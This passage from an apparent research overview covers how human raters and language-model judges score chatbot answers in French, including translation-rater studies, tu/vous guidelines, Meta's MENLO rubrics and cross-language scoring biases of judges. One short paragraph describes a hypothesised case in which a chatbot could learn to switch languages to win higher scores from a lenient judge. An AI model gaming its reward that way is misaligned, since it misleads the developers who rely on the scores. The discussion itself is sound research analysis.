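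The result depends more on the assumptions than on the arithmetic. Raters aren't all equally accurate, some pairs are much harder than others, and errors aren't independent if raters share a blind spot. If nobody on a French panel knows that a rule about residence permits has changed, the raters may agree perfectly on an outdated answer.

The assumption that one answer is better may also be false. Suppose that 75.5% of French users prefer a reply that says *vous*, the others prefer *tu*, and every rater reports their own preference accurately. Two randomly chosen raters will again agree 63% of the time, even though neither is mistaken. A larger panel would identify the majority's preference more reliably, and a chatbot trained on its verdicts would serve the quarter of users who prefer *tu* worse.

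Asking people to judge the same pair twice can help separate error from taste. In the first example, a rater whose errors are random would repeat a verdict only 63% of the time, while in the second the two verdicts would always match. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the order of the answers reversed, and the human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average. This suggests that much of the disagreement among Karya's raters came from stable differences between people rather than careless reading. But a rater can also make the same mistake both times, for example by never checking facts.

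Having many people judge the same pair and explain their choices also helps show whether they disagree about taste or facts. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, and raters explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons. If a French panel splits six to four and the explanations mention tone, the raters probably differ in taste. If the four in the minority mention a factual error that the other six overlooked, the majority is probably wrong.

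How to handle disputed pairs depends on why the raters disagree. Wang and colleagues exclude pairs with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or the raters may have missed something important. This is sensible if the aim is to remove mistakes, but when the disagreement reflects taste, it removes evidence that French speakers want different things.

### What professional translators notice

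Adding more raters can't correct an error that most of them share. The clearest example comes from translation research. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) and professional translators score ten translations of each text on the same scale from 0 to 6. The texts came from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Human translators produced three of the ten German versions and two of the ten English ones, and machines produced the rest. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were judging, so the comparison shows what professional skill adds to being a native speaker.

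| Translation | Crowd workers: score (rank of ten) | Professionals: score (rank of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) |
| English to German, human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) |
| English to German, human P (paraphrased) | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |
| Chinese to English, human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Chinese to English, human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
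| Chinese to English, THUNLP (a machine system) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |

*"Best machine" is the machine translation that the professionals scored highest.*

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first in English and one of the human translations seventh. They also scored much more generously and saw less difference between translations, with scores for German from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 from the professionals.

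The paraphrased German translation helps explain why. Linguists reworded it as freely as possible while keeping the meaning, and the crowd workers scored it below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the original. Raters who share this preference will agree with one another, and hiring more of them will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

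The professionals gave three scores per sentence and the crowd workers one, so the crowd's averages contain more chance variation. But with more than 1,400 sentences per German version, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent tendency. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites an earlier comparison covering 11 languages in which crowd workers also gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

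Weak screening makes the problem worse. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgments at WMT 2019, and fewer than half of the crowd workers' judgments came from people who had passed quality control. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) criticises a well-known claim that a machine had matched human translators in translating Chinese to English. The evaluation behind that claim used bilingual crowd workers and included neither details of their language skills nor agreement figures.

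Unlike translations, chatbot answers have no original to check them against, so the bias towards literal wording may not carry over. Still, the results count against the idea that being a native speaker is enough to qualify a rater. If untrained native speakers overlook stiff wording in a translation, compar:IA's unpaid voters may overlook it in a chatbot's French, particularly when the answer is otherwise helpful. A French project that wants to correct translationese may gain more from a few translators or editors than from thousands of extra votes.

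Professionals also disagree. In a separate exercise, Freitag and colleagues had six translators per language pair mark every error, and counted five points for a major error and one for most minor ones. The strictest rater gave the German translations 45% more error points than the most lenient, and for Chinese to English the difference was 79%. One German rater often used the label for awkward style, while another hardly ever did.

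Freitag and colleagues also calculated how many sentences the professionals would have to mark to reproduce the full ranking closely. The professionals would need to mark 951 per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. For a fixed budget, rating a few sentences from many documents worked better than rating long stretches of a few documents, and using the same sentences for every system made the comparison more precise.

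A small expert team can therefore produce many ratings. The six professionals made about 42,500 ratings of the German translations, more than the roughly 33,000 comparisons made by Community Alignment's 505 raters in France. But each of the professionals' ratings covered only a short segment, usually about a sentence, and a full chatbot answer takes much longer to read and check.

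## Writing rating guidelines for French and other languages

Even well-qualified raters disagree if nobody has told them what to reward. Good guidelines define this before rating begins. A developer with English guidelines can translate them into French cheaply, and translation is enough for some instructions, such as "Mark down an answer that invents a source", because they work in any language.

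Words such as "friendly" and "professional" are harder, because each language expresses them differently. *LikeBench* (2025) includes an English rubric for rating how well a chatbot matches a user's register. When a user writes "lmao" about a comedy film, the top score goes to a reply full of slang and abbreviations, and more reserved replies still earn some credit for using contractions. A French rater couldn't use that last criterion, because French requires contractions such as *j'ai* and *l'ami* even in a court judgment. Casual French has other markers, such as dropping the *ne* in *je sais pas*.

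Languages also differ in how many options they have. Bangla has three words for "you" (*apni*, *tumi* and *tui*), which express different mixtures of respect, equality and intimacy, according to *BanglaSocialBench* (2026). A rating form that offers only "formal" and "informal" can't distinguish all three. In French, *parce que* and *car* both mean "because", so a guideline written for English has no reason to cover the choice between them. French linguists still disagree about what determines that choice, and *The role of context and age* (Blochowiak, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare people with language models.

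### Tu or vous

The most obvious gap in a translated guideline is the choice between *tu* and *vous*. Textbooks recommend *vous* for strangers, older people and superiors, and *tu* for children and peers. Dewaele (2004), in *Vous or tu?*, argues that no such rule captures how people speak. Dewaele asked 125 people, 24 of them native speakers from Europe, which pronoun they would use in everyday requests. The native speakers almost always chose *vous* with strangers, and the older they were, the more consistently they did so. The answers of people who had learned French as a foreign language usually varied more than twice as much. This is a reason to be wary of raters who are fluent but not native speakers. NVIDIA required only fluency for its multilingual comparisons.

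A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it is a stranger that many people use daily and tell private things. Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022), in *The Terms of “You(s)”*, tested formal and informal address with a scripted health chatbot from a Swiss insurer. They recruited 284 people in Switzerland, 136 of them French speakers, and randomly assigned each to one of the two versions. Participants then rated which form they would prefer on a scale from 1 (informal) to 11 (formal). French speakers averaged 7.18, a mild preference for *vous*, while German speakers averaged 4.72.

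The pronoun had no significant effect on their ratings of the chatbot on average, but its effect seemed to depend on the reader's age and gender. Among French-speaking women, willingness to recommend the chatbot rose by about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale with each year of age when it used *vous* and fell by the same amount when it used *tu*, a change of about two points over 30 years. Among men, ratings fell with age when the chatbot used *vous* and changed little when it used *tu*. There were only about 34 French speakers for each combination of pronoun and gender, and they clicked through just the opening of a conversation, so the pattern needs confirming. Still, it is evidence against a guideline that prescribes one pronoun for everybody.

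Few tests examine how chatbots address users in French. *M-IFEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow instructions, includes a French item called "Informal Address", and eight models complied with it 90.9% of the time on average. They can evidently use *tu* when told to, but the test doesn't show which form they would choose without instructions. Fragonara (2025), in *Qu’est-ce qui fait qu’on puisse percevoir un objet*, reports a personal conversation in 2024 in which ChatGPT always used *tu* with a user who had complained of boredom. This is only one conversation, and *tu* may well have been appropriate in it.

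Consistent use of *tu* or *vous* is easier to check than appropriate use, and French speakers care about it. In *DiaBLa* (2019), a study of chats conducted through machine translation, inconsistent pronouns were among the problems they mentioned most. When two consecutive sentences each contained *tu* or *vous*, a system that translated each sentence separately kept the same pronoun 57% of the time, compared with 65% for a system that also used the previous sentence. Chatbots have the whole conversation as context and should do much better, but guidelines can still include a rule that raters mark down any unexplained switch.

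A workable rule would be to follow the user's pronoun, use *vous* if there is no clue, and never switch without a reason. Many answers can avoid the choice. A French recipe, for example, can use infinitives (*battre les œufs*). The default still matters because the audience is mixed. Médiamétrie's *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution* counted 24.5 million chatbot users in France in September 2025, 38.1% of the population, with people aged 15 to 24 especially active.

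### Enthusiasm, spelling and borrowed words

English guidelines often ask for warmth without specifying how much. In 2023 and again in 2024, Fragonara asked ChatGPT whether it would be possible to go out in various French towns if the weather was fine. The 2023 answers were matter-of-fact, while the 2024 answers included approving adjectives, as in *belle sortie* ("lovely outing"). In a conversation about boredom, ChatGPT also offered sympathy (*je suis désolé d'apprendre cela*, "I'm sorry to hear that") and kept asking questions.

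Fragonara suggests that the chatbot prolongs conversations to train itself. More likely, raters had rewarded sympathy and follow-up questions, though 13 exchanges about the weather aren't enough to show which explanation is right. A French guideline could show replies to the same problem at three levels of warmth and mark the preferred one, which would be more useful than the word *chaleureux* alone.

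French speakers disagree about gender-inclusive writing on political and stylistic grounds. Traditional grammar uses the masculine for mixed groups, as in *les étudiants*. Writers who object can name both sexes (*tous et toutes*), add a feminine ending after a dot (*étudiant·es*) or use the neutral pronoun *iel*. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) includes all three in its list of markers. *Gender in video games* (2024) notes that critics find some of these forms awkward or hard to read. Official bodies also favour different solutions. *Les enjeux de la vulgarisation juridique française et européenne* describes an experiment where ChatGPT rewrote legal leaflets under two norms, inclusive writing as practised in France and the gender-neutral wording that European institutions recommend.

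*FairTranslate* (2025) tested models on 806 sentences whose correct French translation contained at least one inclusive form. The models rarely produced these forms unprompted, though explicit instructions helped. Without guidance, two raters may reach opposite verdicts on an answer containing *étudiant·es* for reasons unrelated to its quality. Telling raters to accept the user's convention, and to prefer gender-neutral wording (*le public étudiant*) if the user has none, would remove much of that disagreement.

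Guidelines for French need to tell raters how to treat loanwords, which English guidelines seldom need to address. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025), in *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, cite earlier evidence that a sentence with a loanword is more predictable to language models than the same sentence with a native equivalent. They asked three models to pick out the loanwords in ten languages. The best model averaged only 0.56 in French, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The models had difficulty with *un bon deal*, where a purist would write *accord*. French people who speak no English say *deal*, so Sousa Silva and Ahmadi count it as an ordinary borrowing, but the models consistently failed to label it as one under the most detailed instructions. A rule against "foreign words" would penalise normal French like this, so raters need to know whether the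 developer wants everyday usage or the more purist vocabulary of an official letter.

Typography rules are the easiest guidelines to write. In France, a space goes before a question mark or a colon, quotation marks look like « this », and the decimal separator is a comma. Québec usage normally omits the space before a question mark but keeps it before a colon. Little research covers these details, but *M-IFEval* found that models followed an instruction to write French in capitals 73.4% of the time and in lower case every time, which suggests that even the mechanics of French text are worth checking. An automatic checker could do most of this more cheaply than a rater.

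### Which French?

A guideline for "French" usually means the French of France. A rater from Paris could mistake regional words for errors, such as the Belgian *septante* for seventy (*soixante-dix* in Paris) or *essencerie*, which a driver in Dakar may say instead of *station-service*.

Québec is the best-studied case. *QFrBLiMa* tested eight chatbots on 1,205 pairs of sentences that differ only in a regional term, such as *un puzzle* (France) and *un casse-tête* (Québec) for a jigsaw. The chatbots had to pick the Québec sentence in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if both answers were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 about 76% and GPT-5.4 about 67%. Three smaller open models scored under 12%, mostly because they picked whichever sentence came first. The models ran with reasoning turned off or limited, so the scores may understate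 what they can do. The test also doesn't measure how well they write Québec French.

The regional terms come from the *Grand dictionnaire terminologique*, the Québec government's terminology database. Guideline writers could also use it, but they would need a local reader to check the terms. For example, the benchmark lists *pomme de terre* as a Québec term because it is an uncommon regional name for a plant that the French call *airelle ponctuée*, but it also means "potato" in both Québec and France.

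Region and register also interact. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained nine models further on either formal or informal Québec French. Training on the formal text gave scores that were 5.3 points higher on average on a test of Québec expressions. The study also warns of an "evaluation trap" in which a model trained on informal Québec French can look worse when checked against standard French, because it has learned what it was taught. Human ratings could have the same problem. If a Parisian rater marks down every informal Québec reply as careless, a chatbot trained on those scores will learn to write like a Parisian.

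Fewer resources exist for other regions. *QFrBLiMa* mentions a dataset that distinguishes Belgian, Canadian, Swiss and metropolitan French but includes no African variety. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapts models to Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal, and uses the 235 general French prompts of *M-IFEval* to test how well they follow instructions in French. A good score on these prompts would not show that a model's replies sound natural to French speakers in Dakar.

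### Meta's guidelines for 47 language varieties

MENLO, a dataset that Whitehouse and colleagues built at Meta, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to solve these problems. It starts from audience design, the linguist Allan Bell's 1984 theory that people adjust their style to whoever they are speaking to, as a doctor does when explaining the same illness to a child and to a colleague. People may also imitate a group that isn't present, which Bell called referee design. A French manager does this when using English words in a speech to sound like a Californian entrepreneur. On this view, which answer sounds native depends on the audience.

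Meta wrote prompts that specify the audience. In one template, the user asks how to politely request a second helping of food at the family gathering of a friend of a given nationality. The team wrote the templates in English with blanks for the country, nationality or holiday. Native speakers then translated them into 47 language varieties and filled in the blanks with local details. Naming an audience doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that four models generally struggled to match the formality of different social groups.

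Models current at the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, produced two answers to each prompt. At least three raters scored each answer from 1 ("major failure") to 5 ("excellent") on one of four dimensions.

| Dimension | What raters judge | Topics with their own rubric | Alpha, all varieties | Alpha, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Command of the language, compared with an expert native speaker | Vocabulary and syntax, coherence, grammar, clarity | 0.82 | 0.76 |
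| Tone | Overall style or "voice" | Being helpful, insightful, engaging, fair | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Localized tone | Fit with local culture and ways of speaking | Cultural relevance, formality and politeness, humour, linguistic nuance | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Localized factuality | Accuracy and completeness in the local context | Cultural practices, expressions and concepts, local knowledge | 0.84 | 0.82 |

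*Agreement between raters in the data of Whitehouse and colleagues, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.*

The rubrics divide each broad quality into signs that a rater can look for. A helpful tone requires following the user's instructions and offering emotional support, and a fair tone requires an unbiased stance and no preaching. A reply fails on local facts if it explains basic customs to people who grew up with them, for example by telling a French user who asks what to bring to a dinner that the French enjoy wine. This is a good criterion that a translated test of factual accuracy would miss.

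An outside company supplied three raters per language, "whenever possible" from places where people commonly speak it. All had to pass a fluency test. For 43 of the languages, Meta also hired an expert rater after a half-hour interview. The experts scored a sample of answers as a reference and reported problems with the guidelines. Raters watched a training video, took quizzes and then sat practice tests on each dimension. Anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain.

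The result was 81,014 ratings of 6,423 pairs of answers. Each variety has a similar number of pairs, so French has about 137, spread over four dimensions. Only French from France is included, although English has four varieties and Spanish and Portuguese have two each.

### What an alpha of 0.84 shows

Whitehouse and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.84 and compare it with 0.54 for *PARIKSHA*, the Indian study. The figures measure different things, because the 0.54 is a kappa for choosing between two answers. The *PARIKSHA* raters also scored individual answers, but on a scale from 0 to 2 and on different criteria. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the guidelines.

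Meta's own pilot is a better guide. The researchers first scored localized tone themselves in five languages they spoke (Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian), and struggled to agree. They then rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new rating tool. Across all dimensions, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% in the pilot to 80% in the final data. For localized tone in the five pilot languages, it rose from 75% to 84%, but in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. These gains are modest for so much work, and because the prompts, guidelines and tool all changed at once, the gains can't be attributed to better guidelines alone.

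The 80% is also hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.84. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with what would result from shuffling the ratings among the answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A common version for graded scales squares the gaps between ratings, as weighted kappa does. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so two drawn at random have an average squared gap of 2 × 1.20², or 2.88. If 80% of the ratings of the same answer are within one point of each other, the other 20% are at least two points apart, and they alone contribute 0.20 × 2², or 0.80. Alpha could then be no higher than

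1 − 0.80 / 2.88 ≈ 0.72

The reported figure may use another version of alpha or a filtered set of ratings, or the standard deviation may describe averaged scores. In any case, one pair of ratings in five differed by at least two points, which is the difference between "pass" and "excellent". Alpha can also be high despite many small disagreements. Language models that matched the human score only 30% to 44% of the time still reached an alpha of about 0.80 to 0.86.

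Some of the agreement must come from the instructions and the screening. The practice tests used English examples that the researchers had already scored, so a French rater with different ideas about a good answer had to learn to reproduce those scores before judging any French. Later, staff compared the raters with the experts and corrected systematic differences. This process removes honest differences of taste along with carelessness. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that research without this kind of training finds correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 between people judging formality. Correlation and alpha aren't interchangeable, but the contrast suggests that people don't naturally agree on register as closely as Meta's raters did.

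Guidelines are useful partly because they help people rate answers in the same way. But agreement between raters shows only that they applied the rubric consistently, not that it measures what French speakers want. To test that, a second group of French speakers who had never seen the rubric could choose between the same pairs of answers. If they usually preferred the answer with the higher score, the rubric would reflect their preferences. When Whitehouse and colleagues later asked people to judge an improved model, those people followed the same guidelines, so their judgments were not an independent test of the rubric.

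French raters agreed least about fluency, with an alpha of 0.76. Among the varieties with published figures, only Australian English and Russian were lower. The low agreement on fluency is surprising because grammar has clearer rules than tone. Part of the explanation may be statistical, since most answers scored well on fluency, and the same amount of disagreement produces a lower alpha when scores vary little. The fluency rubric also covers much more than grammar, including sentence variety and concision. French raters may have different standards for good prose, which a rubric written specifically for French could settle.

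### English rubrics and local norms

Meta localized its prompts, but its rubrics vary by type of question, not by language. For formality, the top score goes to a tone "perfectly suited to the context". That wording could apply in Paris or Dhaka because it leaves raters to judge by local norms, which works as long as they know and share those norms. But nobody has written down whether a chatbot should use *vous* with a bank customer, so the next French panel will have to work it out again.

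Other criteria prescribe a style. A reply should ask tailored follow-up questions and show curiosity to earn a high score for being engaging. The description of the top fluency score mentions bullet points. One tone rubric rewards the use of tools such as a "Reels plugin", a reference to Meta's video product. These preferences may suit French users, but they come from the company's idea of a good assistant, and a French teacher might well prefer a developed paragraph to a list.

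A published Danish example shows how such a criterion can decide which reply scores higher. The user asks how to read tiny writing on the wrist during an exam. The reply that refuses to help with cheating and offers study tips scored 2. The reply that explains where to place the notes and how to practise reading them quickly, while advising the user to check the exam rules, scored 4. These scores are consistent with the rubric for a fair tone, which penalises preaching, but they don't show whether Danes in general would prefer the second reply.

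Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers organise what they say. They chose templates to keep the tasks similar across languages, which makes scores for French and Korean easier to compare. A developer who only wants a better French chatbot has less need for that comparability, and could keep the four dimensions while asking French, Belgian, Québécois and Senegalese writers to draft the criteria for tone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a good score on a Western politeness rubric doesn't prove appropriate behaviour everywhere. Politeness differs even between Western languages, since French speakers must choose between "tu" and "vous" where English speakers just say "you".

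### An illustration: two replies about a deposit

The following example, including its scores, is invented. A tenant in Lyon writes: *Bonjour, mon propriétaire refuse de me rendre ma caution. Que me conseillez-vous ?* ("Hello, my landlord refuses to return my deposit. What do you advise?")

Reply A: *Oh non, je suis vraiment désolé pour toi ! Envoie-lui une lettre recommandée. S'il ne répond pas, contacte la commission de conciliation, c'est gratuit. Tu veux que je t'aide à écrire la lettre ?*

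Reply B: *Vous pouvez lui envoyer une lettre recommandée pour réclamer votre caution. S'il ne répond pas, saisissez la commission de conciliation, dont la procédure est gratuite. Souhaitez-vous un modèle de lettre ?*

Both replies recommend a registered letter and then a free conciliation service, and both offer help with the letter. Reply A opens with sympathy and uses *tu*, although the tenant wrote *conseillez-vous*. Reply B uses *vous* and starts with the advice.

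| Rubric | Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Friendly | 5 | 3 |
| | Engaging | 5 | 4 |
| | Useful | 4 | 4 |
| | **Average** | **4.7** | **3.7** |
| Written for French | Pronoun follows the user's and stays the same | 1 | 5 |
| | Warmth in proportion to the problem | 3 | 4 |
| | Useful | 4 | 4 |
| | **Average** | **2.7** | **4.3** |

The same people could rate the replies in both cases and agree perfectly with one another each time. Training on the first set of scores would teach the chatbot to call this tenant *tu*, and training on the second would teach it not to. Raters following Meta's guidelines might miss the problem. Because the prompt is a request for help, they would probably use the rubric for a helpful tone, which covers instructions and emotional support. Formality has a separate rubric for other prompts.

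A French rubric doesn't have to favour formality. If the tenant had written *Salut, mon proprio veut pas me rendre ma caution, tu ferais quoi ?*, reply A would score 5 for its pronoun and reply B would seem cold. If the tenant lived in Montréal, both replies would fail on local accuracy, because landlords in Québec generally can't demand a deposit.

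## Whether a language model can replace the native rater

A judge model does a human rater's work faster and more cheaply. Some judges are reward models, and others are general chatbots instructed to score an answer from 1 to 5 or to pick the better of two, sometimes after writing out their reasoning.

Both of the cheaper approaches to French rely on language models as judges. The clearest sign that English feedback improves French is a gain of 9.8 points after English-only training, but GPT-4 was the only judge. Multilingual training with model-made feedback uses one model to choose the preferred answers and another to judge whether the tuned chatbot is better. If these models judge French poorly, most of the evidence for both approaches is unreliable.

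A language model judge can go wrong by ranking two answers incorrectly, by scoring the same answer differently in different languages, or by preferring answers that native speakers dislike. Researchers test for these faults separately, and judges do much better on some tests than on others.

### Ranking two answers

*M-RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of ranking, has about 2,900 answer pairs in each of 23 languages, including French. The pairs are translated from RewardBench, and each has a known winner, so guessing would score 50%.

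*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of the same name on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The judge learned by imitating the reasoning of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers kept an example only if the larger model reached the right verdict both when reasoning in English and when reasoning in the example's language. They also dropped examples that a smaller model solved every time.

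The table compares mR3 with its base model, with R3 (the same base model trained only on English data), and with a multilingual judge more than three times the size of mR3.

| Judge | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | RewardBench, English | MM-Eval, 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no further training | 88.5% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| R3 14B, English training | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| mR3 14B, training in 72 languages | 89.2% | 90.8% | 86.1% |
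| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.0% | 89.6% | 76.3% |

*Share of pairs ranked correctly, from the results of Anugraha and colleagues.*

On M-RewardBench, the four judges score within about a point of one another. Training in 72 languages raised the starting model's score by 0.7 points, while training in English lowered it by 0.4, though the English-trained model, R3, had only about 4,000 examples. These small differences are consistent with the view that English feedback is largely enough.

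*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports French results for eight other judges on the chat and safety parts of the test. Four general chatbots ranked an average of 87.3% of the French chat pairs correctly, compared with 88.4% in English. The average for four reward models fell further, from 95.5% in English to 89.8% in French, and one of them fell from 97% to 85%. Counting ties as correct raised the chatbots' results somewhat, because whole-number scores often tie.

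These results are good, but the test is lenient for French. Many items depend on an error in mathematics or code, or on whether the chatbot should have refused, and these differences remain after translation. mR3 scored 15 points lower on IndoPref, a test of preferences in Indonesian, although that test may simply be harder.

A judge's ranking score is also a weak guide to how useful it will be in training. Anugraha and colleagues tuned a 30-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO, once on mR3's judgments and once on Nemotron's. Across 23 languages, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with Nemotron, even though mR3 has the higher ranking score in every column of the table. Training with mR3 did give better results on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the conversations, so the win rates reflect a model's judgments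 rather than those of human raters.

### The same answer in 23 languages

A ranking test can't detect a judge that scores every Hindi answer half a point too high. Zhou and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by giving judges the same answers in 23 languages. They used the worse answer from each pair because scores for good answers bunch at the top of the scale.

The chatbots scored each answer from 1 to 5, following a rubric in the same language. The reward models received only the prompt and the answer. Their raw scores have no common scale, so Zhou and colleagues standardised them, and only the order of the scores and the gaps between them are meaningful.

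| Language | Chatbots as judges, average score (1–5) | Reward models, standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

*Selected languages from the results of Zhou and colleagues.*

Hindi answers scored 0.51 points higher than Italian answers with identical content. French scored second lowest with the chatbot judges and fourth lowest with the reward models. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this, because clumsy Hindi should lower an answer's score.

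The bias causes problems when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues applied one threshold, the median score, to the safety answers in all languages. With one version of the Skywork reward model, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. Yet the model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, so a ranking test would have shown little of this bias.

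One prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, the model correctly ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, which was too low to pass, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, which was high enough.

A developer who used a single score threshold to select training examples would therefore keep more weak answers in Hindi than in French. This affects RLHF less because it compares answers to the same prompt. But if a chatbot answers one French prompt in several languages, a judge that is lenient towards Ukrainian might reward the Ukrainian answer, and the chatbot could learn to switch languages to raise its score. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

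They tested two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B, on safety and difficult chat. Scores for the same content differed across languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points, and French was among the three most strictly scored languages in three of the four tests. Both models date from 2025, so newer judges may score more evenly.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are more generous when they are unsure of a language. To measure this, they added up how surprising a model found each token of an answer:

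surprise = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Languages with more surprising text got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Within a single language, however, the more surprising chat answers tended to score lower. The language of an answer also helped to predict its score even after the researchers allowed for surprise, so uncertainty is probably only part of the cause.

Subtracting each language's average score corrects much of the bias. With the averages in the table, a French answer that scores 3.5 ranks above a Hindi answer that scores 3.6, because the French answer is 0.27 above its language's average and the Hindi answer is 0.11 below. This kind of correction narrowed the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. It couldn't remove the whole gap because scores vary more in some languages than in others, and a change of language raises some answers' scores more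 than others. The averages also have to come from the same content in every language, or the correction will hide real differences in quality.

### Consistency and the language of the instructions

Fu and Liu (2025) examined the same problem with five judges and parallel texts in 25 languages. According to a survey of multilingual judging, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it. This figure measures how consistently a judge scores the same content across languages, not how well it agrees with people.

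Kappa can be low, around 0.3, even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose a judge gives 90% of answers a 5 and the rest a 4, in both French and Spanish. The scores would match by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match 87% of the time, kappa is (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) report this problem in a similar experiment in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. Most of their texts were human-written reference answers, which earn high marks almost automatically, so kappa fell towards zero even though the raw scores largely agreed. They took this design from Fu and Liu, whose 0.3 may therefore exaggerate how inconsistent judges are.

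Their own results contain a more awkward inconsistency. They collected over a million scores from four open judge models in 27 languages, with up to nine versions of the instructions. One comparison changed only the language of the instructions, from English to the language of the text being scored.

| Judge | Change for French text | Average change, 19 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.24 | +0.83 |
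| Aya Expanse 32B | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.74 | −0.10 |

*Change in average score on a five-point scale when the instructions are in the language of the text instead of English, from the results of Mehrabi and colleagues.*

Translating the instructions into French, with the texts unchanged, raised one judge's scores by more than a point and lowered another's by about three quarters of a point. Some of the translated instructions may have been poor, because native speakers checked them in only some of the languages. Aya's average for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points.

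Translated instructions could also explain part of the half-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found, because their chatbots received the rubric in the language of each answer. But translation can't explain the whole gap, since the reward models had no rubric and still gave higher scores to answers in languages with less text.

The best language for the instructions depends on the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human ratings of translations involving African languages. Gemma's scores were closest to the human ratings when the instructions were in the language of the text, but Aya's were furthest from them in that case. mR3 did best with English instructions. A developer who wants a judge for French has to test that judge with both English and French instructions, and the study includes no human ratings of French to test against.

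### Do judges agree with native speakers?

The best evidence on French comes from MENLO, Meta's dataset of chatbot answers rated by native speakers under detailed rubrics. The chatbots wrote these answers directly in each language, so they can contain faults that a translated test would not. Whitehouse and colleagues set aside 1,766 pairs of answers and asked eight models to score both answers in each pair. They then checked whether the scores gave the same result as the human ratings (a win for either answer, or a tie).

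The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the human result 59.2% of the time. That is further above chance than the same score would be on M-RewardBench, because there are three possible results instead of two, but the judge still got about two pairs in five wrong. The judges also did better when they saw both answers together. When GPT-4.1 scored each answer separately, it matched the human result only 41.7% of the time. Rubrics helped most when the judge saw one answer at a time, adding 2.5 points on average.

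Whitehouse and colleagues then trained two judges on most of the remaining pairs. A judge earned a point for each score that matched the human one, half a point for each score one step away, and another point for getting the result of the comparison right. Llama 4 Scout improved from 56.3% to 62.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3 4B from 57.1% to 60.0%. Training on the English pairs alone made results across the 47 language varieties worse. On translated tests, R3 had lost almost nothing from English-only training, so this result is a reason not to rely on such tests.

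French was one of the varieties that gained most from training in all the languages. On a measure that gives equal weight to each of the five scores, Qwen3 4B improved by 17.7 points in French. But the test set has only about 38 pairs per variety, so a few different verdicts could change a French result considerably.

Judges were better at assessing tone than local facts. On the same measure, the untrained Qwen3 4B scored 43.1 for tone, about 32 for fluency and 22.5 for accuracy in the local context, and the order was similar for other models. Training barely improved the score for local accuracy. A judge that doesn't know how a French family celebrates *la Chandeleur* can't tell whether an answer about it is right, and training it to score answers won't teach it that.

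### When a chatbot trains to please the judge

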